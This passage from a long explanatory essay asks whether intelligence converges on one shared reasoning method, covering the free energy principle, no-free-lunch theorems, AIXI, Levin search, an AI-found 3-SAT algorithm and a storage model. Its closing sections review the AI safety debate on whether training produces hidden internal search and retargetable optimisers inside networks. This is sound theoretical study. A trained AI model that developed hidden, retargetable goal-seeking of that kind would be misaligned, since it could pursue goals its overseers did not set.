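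Friston replied in a commentary published with the article that both uses are ordinary Markov blankets in different settings, and that the principle does use them to model the real boundaries of living things. He agreed that no single blanket is privileged. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) preferred a continuum between useful fictions and real boundaries in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. Friston's reading is compatible with this view, but each case would need its own evidence.

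### What experiments can test

Friston's wording is more modest than the slogan that everything minimises free energy. Friston and colleagues write that a persisting system "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference", and deny that the principle is a claim that such systems minimise variational free energy. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston says the brain looks "as if" it were making sense of its inputs. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, compares the principle to Galileo's law for a ball rolling without friction, which holds exactly only in an idealised model.

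*A reply to Byrnes on the free energy principle* compares the principle to stationary action and Noether's theorem, as a mathematical structure for developing models. The comparison is fair, but it means that the free energy principle is no more evidence of a shared mechanism than stationary action is, since a bead and a brain can both fit the description.

Particular models make claims that are easier to prove wrong. In predictive coding, higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones, which send back errors. When uncertainties are bell-shaped, the estimate that minimises free energy also minimises the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance. If an animal expects 20 degrees with a variance of 4, and its skin registers 26 with a variance of 2, the best estimate is 24. Researchers can look for neurons that signal prediction errors. They have also used predictive coding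 to explain attention and binocular rivalry, in which perception alternates between different images shown to the two eyes.

These models do not need the disputed proofs. Biehl and colleagues say that their criticisms do not apply to approaches that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy. Aguilera and colleagues agree that predictive coding and active inference do not wholly depend on the core mathematics, but add that both draw much of their support from it. That support now looks weaker, so the models have to be justified by how well they predict data.

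In the 2022 DishBrain experiment, researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simple version of the video game *Pong*. The neurons received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed, and rallies became somewhat longer. Friston's theory suggested this kind of feedback, so the result counts in its favour, but *A reply to Byrnes on the free energy principle* grants that other explanations should be possible.

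### A uniform cortex or a box of tools

Anatomy offers some support for a shared method. In the 1970s Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same circuit throughout. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* builds on this to argue that people learn all their significant mental algorithms. On this view, only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate.

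Experiments on ferrets make the idea plausible. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, and the ferrets could use the rerouted signals to see. The map of angles was less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex, which suggests that the areas are similar but not interchangeable.

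Face recognition is the standard evidence on the other side. Some people can't recognise faces after brain damage but can still recognise most objects. A patient known as C.K. had the reverse problem after a head injury. Both cases are hard to explain if a single undivided process recognises both faces and objects.

But specialised areas can come from general learning. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas but did develop areas for other things, such as hands. Existing connections probably also help to determine where a specialised area forms, since people blind from birth show face-selective activity in a similar place when they touch model faces.

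A uniform cortex would also leave much of the brain unexplained. Marblestone, in *A lightly-edited email conversation*, notes that one learning rule could produce many different local computations. Other structures seem to have different functions, such as decision-making in the basal ganglia and memory and navigation in the hippocampus. Marblestone would still call 20 or 30 basic algorithms a small number, and that is reasonable for a science of the brain, but it is not convergence on one method.

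The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people rely on an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics. A fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running so as to keep the angle of gaze constant, without calculating the ball's parabola or its action. Another heuristic, take-the-best, decides which of two cities is larger by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first one that distinguishes them.

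Simple rules can predict slightly better than methods that optimise. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the heuristic take-the-best with multiple regression, which minimises squared error, on 20 data sets. Regression fitted the original data better, with 77% of choices right against 75%. On new cases take-the-best was right 71% of the time against 68% for regression, and it used an average of 2.4 clues instead of 7.7. The margin is small, and the result shows only that people could do well with heuristics, not how often they use them.

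A toolbox of reasoning methods also needs a way to choose among them. *General evolvable brains* suggests a very large set of modules with simple, general ways to search for useful combinations. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* argues that the modules might have to exist before learning begins, because a learner with no built-in sense of which problems matter faces a "combinatorial explosion" of possible behaviours.

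A comment on *Is general intelligence simple* describes a middle position, in which a general process builds special-purpose ones. This fits the monkeys' face areas better than either extreme. It also means that specialised skills don't rule out broad gains, because improving the general process could help in many fields.

### AI systems that optimise while answering

Most neural networks use optimisation during training and then compute an answer in a fixed number of steps. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants systems to optimise when they answer, too. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) describes a design in which a world model predicts the results of possible actions. The system searches for actions that achieve a task objective while respecting guardrail objectives for safety.

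LeCun does not expect one search procedure to be enough. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says there is "no single magic bullet for every problem". His example is the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program whose designers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, thought it could solve any problem for which it could check a proposed answer. The search is usually far too long. LeCun also says that pure language models do no search, but it is an empirical question whether ordinary networks learn to search internally.

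Energy-based models are one way to answer questions by optimisation. They learn a score, called the energy, that is low when an answer fits the question. If the energy for some question were (y − 3)², a program that started at y = 0 and subtracted a quarter of the slope from y at each step would reach 1.5, 2.25 and then 2.625, approaching the minimum at 3. This energy is not a variational free energy, because it scores a single answer and does not average over a distribution of causes.

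*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language. The model starts with a random guess at the next token (a word or part of one) and improves it in steps that lower the energy. Training compares the final guess with the real token and adjusts the energy so that these steps end closer to the real token. The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

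| Text | Standard transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Matching brackets | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model was worse on familiar text but better on three of the four other tests. Its performance also improved up to 35% faster as the researchers increased resources such as data. Unlike a standard transformer, it can use extra computation on a single token. Taking more descent steps and choosing the lowest-energy answer from several attempts improved its results by up to 29%.

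The models were small, and the comparison left out written reasoning, the main way that language models use extra computation. Gladstone and colleagues found that models of this size did not benefit from writing out their reasoning. They expect the advantage to grow at a thousand times the scale, but did not test this. According to a blog post, *Energy-Based Transformers* (2026), no independent laboratory had published a replication ten months later.

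The training details also count against treating descent as a ready-made general skill, because the network has to learn an energy function on which descent leads to useful answers. Without random variation in step size during training, the gain from extra computation on the bracket test fell from 18.7% to 0.2%. *NRGPT* (2025) builds a similar descent into a GPT-style model, so it too doesn't show that ordinary training would discover the method.

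Some of the claims come from vendors. *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning* (Payne, 2026) reports that Logical Intelligence introduced an energy-based system, Kona 1.0, in January and planned trials with manufacturers and energy firms. LeCun chairs the company's research board. Briefly's *A Yann LeCun-Linked Startup Charts a New Path to AGI* repeats a claim that Kona, using one graphics processor, solves sudoku many times faster than leading language models. Ordinary sudoku programs also solve the puzzles in a fraction of a second, so the result is little evidence of general reasoning. The company says in a statement carried by SpaceDaily that general intelligence will not come from "any single model class".

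Active-inference agents follow Friston's theory more closely. They usually choose plans by expected free energy, a related quantity that rewards both preferred outcomes and useful information. In 2025 the company VERSES, where Friston was chief scientist, presented AXIOM, an agent that learned simple video games within 10,000 steps of play. This result also comes from a vendor, and the team had designed the games for the purpose. AXIOM learns quickly partly because it has built-in assumptions that scenes consist of objects and that these objects move in mostly straight stretches and interact only occasionally.

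## What theory proves about a method for every problem

The built-in assumptions that helped AXIOM learn its games would probably slow it down in a game where they were false. The no-free-lunch theorems make this trade-off exact. Averaged over every possible problem, all methods do equally well. David Wolpert proved this for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved it for optimisation in 1997.

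### No free lunch on three points

Three points, a, b and c, can each have a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. A search method tries to find a 1 by checking one point at a time, never the same one twice. The table shows how many checks each of two methods needs.

| Values at a, b, c | Checking a, then b, then c | Checking c, then b, then a |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
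| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method needs one check for four of the functions, two checks for two and three checks for one.

A method that uses what it has seen to choose the next point does no better. When any such method runs on each of the eight functions until it has checked every point, it produces a list of values for each function, in the order it saw them. Two different functions can't give the same list, because the same values would lead the method to the same points, and the functions would then agree everywhere. There are eight functions and eight possible lists, so each list appears exactly once. Any score based only on the values seen therefore has the same total over the eight functions for every method, including one that moves towards lower values when searching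 for the highest. The argument works for any finite set of points and values.

In the learning version, someone sees the values at a and b and has to guess the value at c. Two functions fit any values they see, one with a 0 at c and the other with a 1, so every guessing rule is right half the time.

These results assume that all eight functions count equally. Suppose instead that the values never fall from a to c, which leaves 000, 001, 011 and 111. Checking c first then finds a 1 on the first check if there is one, while starting from a takes two checks on average. A method can therefore do better than others across a class of problems if its inductive bias (the patterns it tends to assume when the data leave the answer open) matches a pattern the problems share.

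### Simplicity in real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that real problems share a pattern, simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs the data. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results, since at most about one string in a billion can be shortened by 31 bits. So if all problems count equally, nearly all of them are noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

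No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, but any compressed file gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors. If a classifier gives high probabilities to the correct labels, a code based on those probabilities can store the labels in few bits, although the classifier takes up space too. For example, 10,000 yes-or-no labels might take 3,000 bits and the classifier 2,000, for a total of 5,000. The chance that random labels would compress that far is less than 1 in 2⁴⁹⁹⁹. Most of the real data sets that Goldblum and colleagues tried, including tables and images, compressed well.

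They also reshaped tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks' bias towards simple patterns was enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new cases. GPT-3 assigned far higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas than to those with longer ones, and even untrained GPT models had some of this bias.

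The no-free-lunch theorems therefore do not rule out a learner that does well on most problems people care about. (People mostly collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, so the evidence covers those problems better than it covers the world at large.) But a general learner need not use a single method of reasoning, because it can be a collection of different algorithms. Goldblum and colleagues describe a learner that tries many learning algorithms and keeps whichever does best on data reserved for testing. They found that choosing among many candidates this way reduces accuracy only slightly.

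### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff built the preference for simplicity into an ideal predictor. It gives every program that could generate a sequence of bits a weight of 2^(−l), where l is the program's length in bits. It discards each program whose output doesn't match the data, and uses the weights of the rest to predict the next bit. After 010101, a 20-bit program that alternates forever has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program that outputs only 1s from then on.

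If a program of length l generates the sequence, a predictor that always chooses the bit with more weight makes at most l mistakes, however long the sequence runs. With a suitable way of encoding programs, the weights add up to no more than 1. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the larger share was on the wrong bit. The true program is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below that program's weight of 2^(−l), which means it can halve at most l times.

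This comes close to proving that a single method exists for all prediction, assuming only that some program generates the data. But no computer can carry out the method, because the weights can't be calculated exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, changing machines adds at most 1,000 to the limit on mistakes. That makes no difference over an endless sequence, but for a learner with 500 observations the limit no longer guarantees anything. Someone could also design a machine on which a bizarre rule has the shortest program. Solomonoff induction therefore has an inductive bias, like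 any other learner, which comes from the choice of machine.

### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no simple computable predictor can come close to Solomonoff's, even with unlimited time and data. Legg counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For any computable predictor, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. We can build it one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far and adding the opposite of its guess. If a predictor guesses 0 first and then always expects the last bit to repeat, the sequence is 101010 and so on.

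A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers, so the sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity of more than n bits. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least n bits, minus a small constant.

Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because one can write down whichever bit it gives the lower probability. Including computing time in the measure of complexity doesn't help either, since flipping a bit takes almost no time.

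The theorem limits how short a general predictor can be, but it doesn't determine whether the predictor uses one method or many. Legg describes a powerful predictor that combines a short search procedure with a number h, rather than using a large collection of special tricks. The number h is the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until h of them have printed enough, and then follows one whose output matches the data so far. Writing down h takes about n bits, so this predictor is almost as simple as the theorem allows. Nearly all of its complexity is in h, which no general procedure can compute, and very little is in its method.

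Legg's theorem also sets a loose limit for modern networks, and computing time would be a far tighter one. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights could in principle hold 16 trillion bits of complexity, so the theorem would not rule out its learning every sequence that a one-gigabyte program can generate.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that fits its experience so far as a possible environment and gives shorter programs more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI treats every problem as optimisation but, like Solomonoff's method, can't be run on a computer. It pursues a goal because Hutter made reward part of its input. Solomonoff induction uses the same programs and weights but doesn't choose actions, so in the ideal theory good prediction does not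 by itself produce agency.

The choice of reference machine matters much more for an agent than for a predictor. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI may never do so if the machine is badly chosen.

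Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes several ways this can happen. Under a "dogmatic prior", AIXI follows whatever fixed policy the machine's designer picked, as long as the expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. The prior gives most of its weight to worlds in which departing from that policy ends all reward, so AIXI never departs from it and never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whether or not its guess was right.

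Another case is the indifference prior, which makes all actions look equally good. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and only the first choice matters. The reference machine reads one extra bit at the start of each program and, if that bit is 1, swaps the agent's action for the other one. Every environment then has two versions with the same length and therefore the same weight. Whatever action 0 leads to in one version, action 1 leads to in the other, so the two actions have the same expected reward. Adding one bit for each step extends the construction to any fixed number of steps, but it fails if the agent also cares about what happens later.

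A third prior stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action. These machines are contrived, and exploration can repair some of the damage, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Even so, the examples prove that a fully general method can behave very badly if it starts with the wrong assumptions.

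### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal method that a computer can run, now called Levin search. It works on any problem for which a program can check a proposed answer, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of length l a 2^(−l) share of the time, and checks their outputs. If some program of length l finds and checks an answer in t steps, Levin search finds one in about 2^l × t steps. This slowdown factor of 2^l does not increase with the size of the problem.

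But the slowdown is usually enormous. For a program of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, it can be a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If that program would solve the problem in a microsecond, Levin search could take 4 × 10¹⁶ years, about three million times the age of the universe.

Knowledge can reduce this factor. If the programming language includes a short command for a useful routine, a solution that took 100 bits might take only 30, which would lower the factor to about a billion. Similarly, AlphaEvolve avoids going through every program because its language model generates plausible ones. In both cases the outer search stays the same, and most of the improvement comes from knowledge about which programs are worth trying.

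### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter found a way to avoid Levin's large multiplier, which he presents in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The user supplies any program that solves the problem, however slowly. Hutter's algorithm then goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for a proof that some other program p always gives the same answers and finishes within a time t_p(x) on input x. While this continues, it also calculates the time limits of the programs found so far and runs the one with the best limit. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total time as proportional to

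5·t_p(x) + d·(time to compute t_p(x)) + c

where c and d depend on p but not on x. For large enough inputs, if the time limit is quick to compute, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program with a provable time limit. The word "provable" matters, because Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some problems there is no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones.

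Before the algorithm can use p, it has to find the proof about p, and the constant c includes the time this search takes. A proof of 1,000 bits might come after about 10³⁰¹ others. The factor of 5 therefore applies only to inputs so large that no computer will ever receive them.

In theory, one method for every well-defined problem does exist. Hutter's algorithm is a short program that solves any such problem almost as fast as any program can provably solve it, in the limit of large inputs. It is useless in practice, so a capable system would have no reason to rely on it. For the convergence claim to be realistic, the shared method must also work well on problems of ordinary size.

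### NP-completeness

In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found a more practical kind of generality. They studied NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They showed that every problem in NP can be translated into a single search problem, in which the task is to make a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each of its variables.

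The usual form of that problem is 3-SAT. It has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three statements about the variables to be true, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition at once.

Suppose someone wants to colour a map in red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. To turn this into 3-SAT, they make three variables for each country, which for France are "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". One condition for each country requires at least one of its variables to be true. Each border adds three conditions, one for each colour, such as "France is not red, or Spain is not red". (These have two parts rather than the three that 3-SAT uses, but repeating one part fixes that.) A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes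 a problem with 150 variables and 410 conditions, and any solution gives a colouring of the map.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, puts the number of known examples in the tens of thousands. They include map colouring, planning the shortest tour of a list of cities, and finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

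This is the best theoretical support for the idea of a shared method, because only the description changes from one problem to the next. But the translation doesn't provide a fast way to solve the shared problem. Trying every combination of values for the map would take about 10⁴⁵ attempts. The P versus NP question is whether a fast method exists for every case. Fortnow believes none exists, because such a method would have to find a solution in a search space with almost no structure to guide it.

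Translation can also make an easy problem harder by hiding its structure. A puzzle made up of clues such as "an odd number of these four switches are on" can be solved quickly by elimination, as in school algebra. But some such puzzles take standard solvers exponentially long once they are translated into 3-SAT, even though those solvers do well on many other problems. A system that could use both methods would do better than one that translated everything.

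### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For decades the best known algorithms for 3-SAT took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers have since assumed it to prove hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems.

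The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced such an algorithm, found by one of its models, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing about 14 million tokens. Both companies provided computer-checked proofs. Within a month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that they developed it with extensive help from ChatGPT.

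Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time for n variables as roughly

2^(C·n·log log n/√log n)

where C is a constant. The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction log log n/√log n is 0.97 for a million variables. It is still 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

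The improvement is slow because of how the algorithm works. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's version turns the formula into a network of K nodes, with a string of bits on the link between each pair and a table of numbers at each node. The number of solutions is the product of the tables, summed over all possible strings. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of easier ones, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level allows K to be squared, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent per bit by √2. The exponent per bit therefore falls only as 1/√log K, so making it ten times smaller requires making log K a hundred times larger.

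The refutation also disproves the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned versions of the problem with longer conditions. Results that assumed either hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow notes that those results may still be true. Some problems directly gain a faster algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of Independent Set, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network with no links between them. Independent Set translates into 3-SAT without much increase in size.

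Other problems gain nothing, because the translation makes them too large. Fortnow's examples are the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithms still take about 2^n steps, and Subset Sum, for which they take about 2^(n/2). The same happens when the chosen points have to form a connected group. The natural translation for n points uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent of about n·√log n·log log n, so the method is slower than trying all 2^n groups.

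Much of the older theory survives in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. The conjecture allows algorithms like the new ones but rules out, for example, solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results follow from it with a tiny loss in the exponent. P versus NP also remains open. Fortnow points out that even solving every problem in NP in less than exponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm much faster than the new ones.

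### Why the new algorithms are impractical

Neither company's algorithm is useful for solving real problems. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination when there are fewer than about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second version does the same when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (a clause is one of the formula's conditions). For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

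Majdoddin estimated that Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and then improved the algorithm to reduce this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). For formulas with only one clause per variable, the improvements reduced the crossover from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. Better constants won't make the approach practical, because Majdoddin also proved that, with this way of translating 3-SAT, no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

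In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique in practical 3-SAT solvers. A solver that uses this technique guesses values until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a condition that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it. This can take exponential time in the worst case, but it works well on many practical problems. Even a proof that P and NP are different would not change this, because it would only rule out a method that is fast on every case.

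## Why training might favour one shared method or many separate ones

The theorems don't rule out a shared method that works well on the problems people care about. Whether a network learns one depends on training, which changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. A common argument is that a shared method takes up less of the network than many separate ones. A simple model shows when that is true.

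### A storage model

Suppose a network has to handle N domains, such as rivers, orbits and light rays. If a separate solver for each domain takes s units of storage, all of them together take N·s. A shared method takes M units once, plus d units to describe each domain to it, for a total of M + N·d. The shared method is smaller when

N > M/(s − d)

With values invented for illustration (M = 10,000, s = 500 and d = 100), separate solvers and the shared method take the same number of units at 10,000/(500 − 100) = 25 domains. For 10 domains, separate solvers take 5,000 units and the shared method takes 11,000. For 100 domains, separate solvers take 50,000 and the shared method takes 20,000.

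In the model, d is the effort of describing a problem. It corresponds to formulating a problem in engineering, which is often most of the work. As d approaches s, the advantage of sharing one method disappears.

A shared method may also be slow. A network does a limited amount of computation for each answer, so the steps it spends on a general procedure can't be used for anything else. Let r be the value of those lost steps per domain, in units of storage. The break-even point is then M/(s − d − r).

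| Description cost d | Running cost r | Break-even number of domains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 450 | 0 | 200 |
| 500 or more | 0 | none: separate solvers are always smaller |
| 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 100 | 400 or more | none: separate solvers always cost less |

A network could also combine a shared method with specialised ones. *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post about the drawbacks of generality, argues that specialised solutions suit patterns that keep recurring. Suppose a special rule answers in 2 steps and the general method in 50, but the rule needs 400 extra units of storage. The extra storage is probably worthwhile in a domain that comes up a million times, where the rule saves 48 million steps, but not in one that comes up three times, where it saves 144.

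The model compares finished networks and leaves out how training produces them. With 30 domains, separate solvers take 15,000 units and the shared method takes 13,000. But a network that still has all its separate solvers and has built half of the shared method uses 20,000. If the half-built method doesn't yet improve any predictions, training in small steps may never complete it.

### How many systems would be enough

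Branwen concedes that a network modelling only Pluto's orbit would probably never learn a variational method, which fits the storage model. The network has only one system and one quantity to handle, so it can build both into a direct solution that takes 500 units. The shared method would take 10,100. *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that general abilities need a network large enough to run them, data on which easier solutions fail, and enough training to find them.

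Nobody can yet say how many systems a model would have to be trained on to develop a general method. In Branwen's example, Pluto might be safe to model, but adding a few thousand planetary systems around other stars might begin to produce a general module for maximising whatever quantity it is given. Branwen also points out that it is unclear what counts as one data set, since people can always lump data sets together or split them.

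The planetary systems in the example all obey the same law of gravity, so one special-purpose program could step any of them forward from its masses, positions and velocities. Several thousand planetary systems may therefore count as a single domain, and N would still be 1. The training data would favour a variational method only if it included systems so different that no ordinary solver covers many of them.

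Branwen does give an example of variety producing generality. In CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned them individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones. But these levels, too, all belong to one game.

### Vendrov's case against internal search

Much of the debate about shared methods is over internal search, in which a trained network generates and compares candidate plans or answers. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that training might favour internal search because it is compact. A network that can search for good actions doesn't have to store one for every situation.

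Ivan Vendrov objected in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that compact programs are often slow. His extreme example is a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. This is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort 10 items. Programmers often accept slow code if it is short and easy to write, because their own time costs more than the computer's.

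Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, works under different limits. Vendrov gives the example of a computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training looks for the weights that give the best approximate answers within that budget. A shorter method has little advantage, and a search uses steps that could have run better heuristics.

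Vendrov accepts that training favours simplicity in some sense, but thinks it favours small weights rather than short descriptions. Weight decay, a common training technique, in effect penalises the sum of the squared weights. A million weights of 0.01 have the same sum of squares as a single weight of 10, although a million separate weights could take far longer to describe.

The argument has exceptions. In randomly generated mazes there may be no shortcut that beats searching, so a network might learn to search. Evolution was also under more pressure to compress than gradient descent is, because a genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain.

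Vendrov's argument applies only to methods that compare many candidates. A thermostat compares the present temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off, without considering other plans. A network could learn a more elaborate version of this, and so show goal-directed behaviour without search.

### Wentworth's reply

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied that critics had the wrong picture of search. People planning a shopping trip work through one constraint at a time instead of listing complete trips and comparing them. Someone with a full diary first looks for a free hour, since that rules out the most options, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. If they are buying frozen food, they also choose an hour that lets them go straight home afterwards.

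Splitting a problem into parts that hardly affect one another can save a great deal of work. A plan with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion versions. If the choices are nearly independent, a planner can settle them one at a time and consider only 100 options. Leon Lang, a commenter, objected that finding an open shop still means going through a list of shops. Wentworth answered that listing options is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work lies in making it small.

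Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that the goal can change while the process stays the same. This also helps within a single problem. A program planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to look first for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco. A search built for one fixed goal would need extra machinery for each of these smaller problems.

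Wentworth also answers the objection that search is only fast with heuristics, and that heuristics are too specialised to be general. One reply is that there are general ways to produce them. In *problem relaxation*, a planner ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem and uses its solution as a guide. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line to the exit, so straight-line distance is a reasonable guide to which passage to try next.

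The other reply is that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. It helps a busy person to look for free time first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Straight-line distance is a useful guide for planning road trips between most pairs of cities. Wentworth explains this by arguing that everyone in an environment faces the same few constraints, such as time and money, whatever their goals.

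In the storage model, a heuristic that serves many goals is stored once, as part of M, so each new goal takes little extra storage to describe. This is a good reason to expect a shared planner within one environment. It gives less support to Branwen's argument, because rivers, orbits and light rays are different environments, and each may need its own heuristics.

Wentworth still relies partly on compactness. If a method needs fewer weights, the remaining weights can vary, so more settings of the network produce that method, which makes training more likely to find it. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, added a reason that doesn't depend on compactness. An agent in the real world keeps meeting situations it could not have memorised, and may not survive if it can't work out what to do.

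Vendrov replied that the post had substantially changed his mind. He now expected training to produce something like A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial route to extend. But he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to networks that can loop. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. That reservation is weaker now because language models routinely write out long chains of reasoning, in which they can return to a subproblem.

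Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument. If most of a network's weights were free to vary, he said, researchers should be able to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but they could only roughly halve such models before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that having even half the directions free would be a lot, and that removing weights might not be the right test. For example, if a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, but deleting either ruins the result. Bushnaq's calculations also suggested that networks with fewer independent features have more weight settings that work equally well. Vendrov said a proof that small weights and short descriptions are roughly equivalent would settle the matter for him.

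Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov thinks a person who considers a few dozen possibilities is hardly searching, while Wentworth treats human planning as a model of search. A later post, *Searching for Search* (2022), says it is unclear what search is, or which algorithms to expect in neural networks. Wentworth's definition is more useful for the question of a shared method, because a program that accepts any Lagrangian and solves the resulting equations of motion would be a shared method even if it never compared two paths.

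### Compact, ensemble and adaptable intelligence

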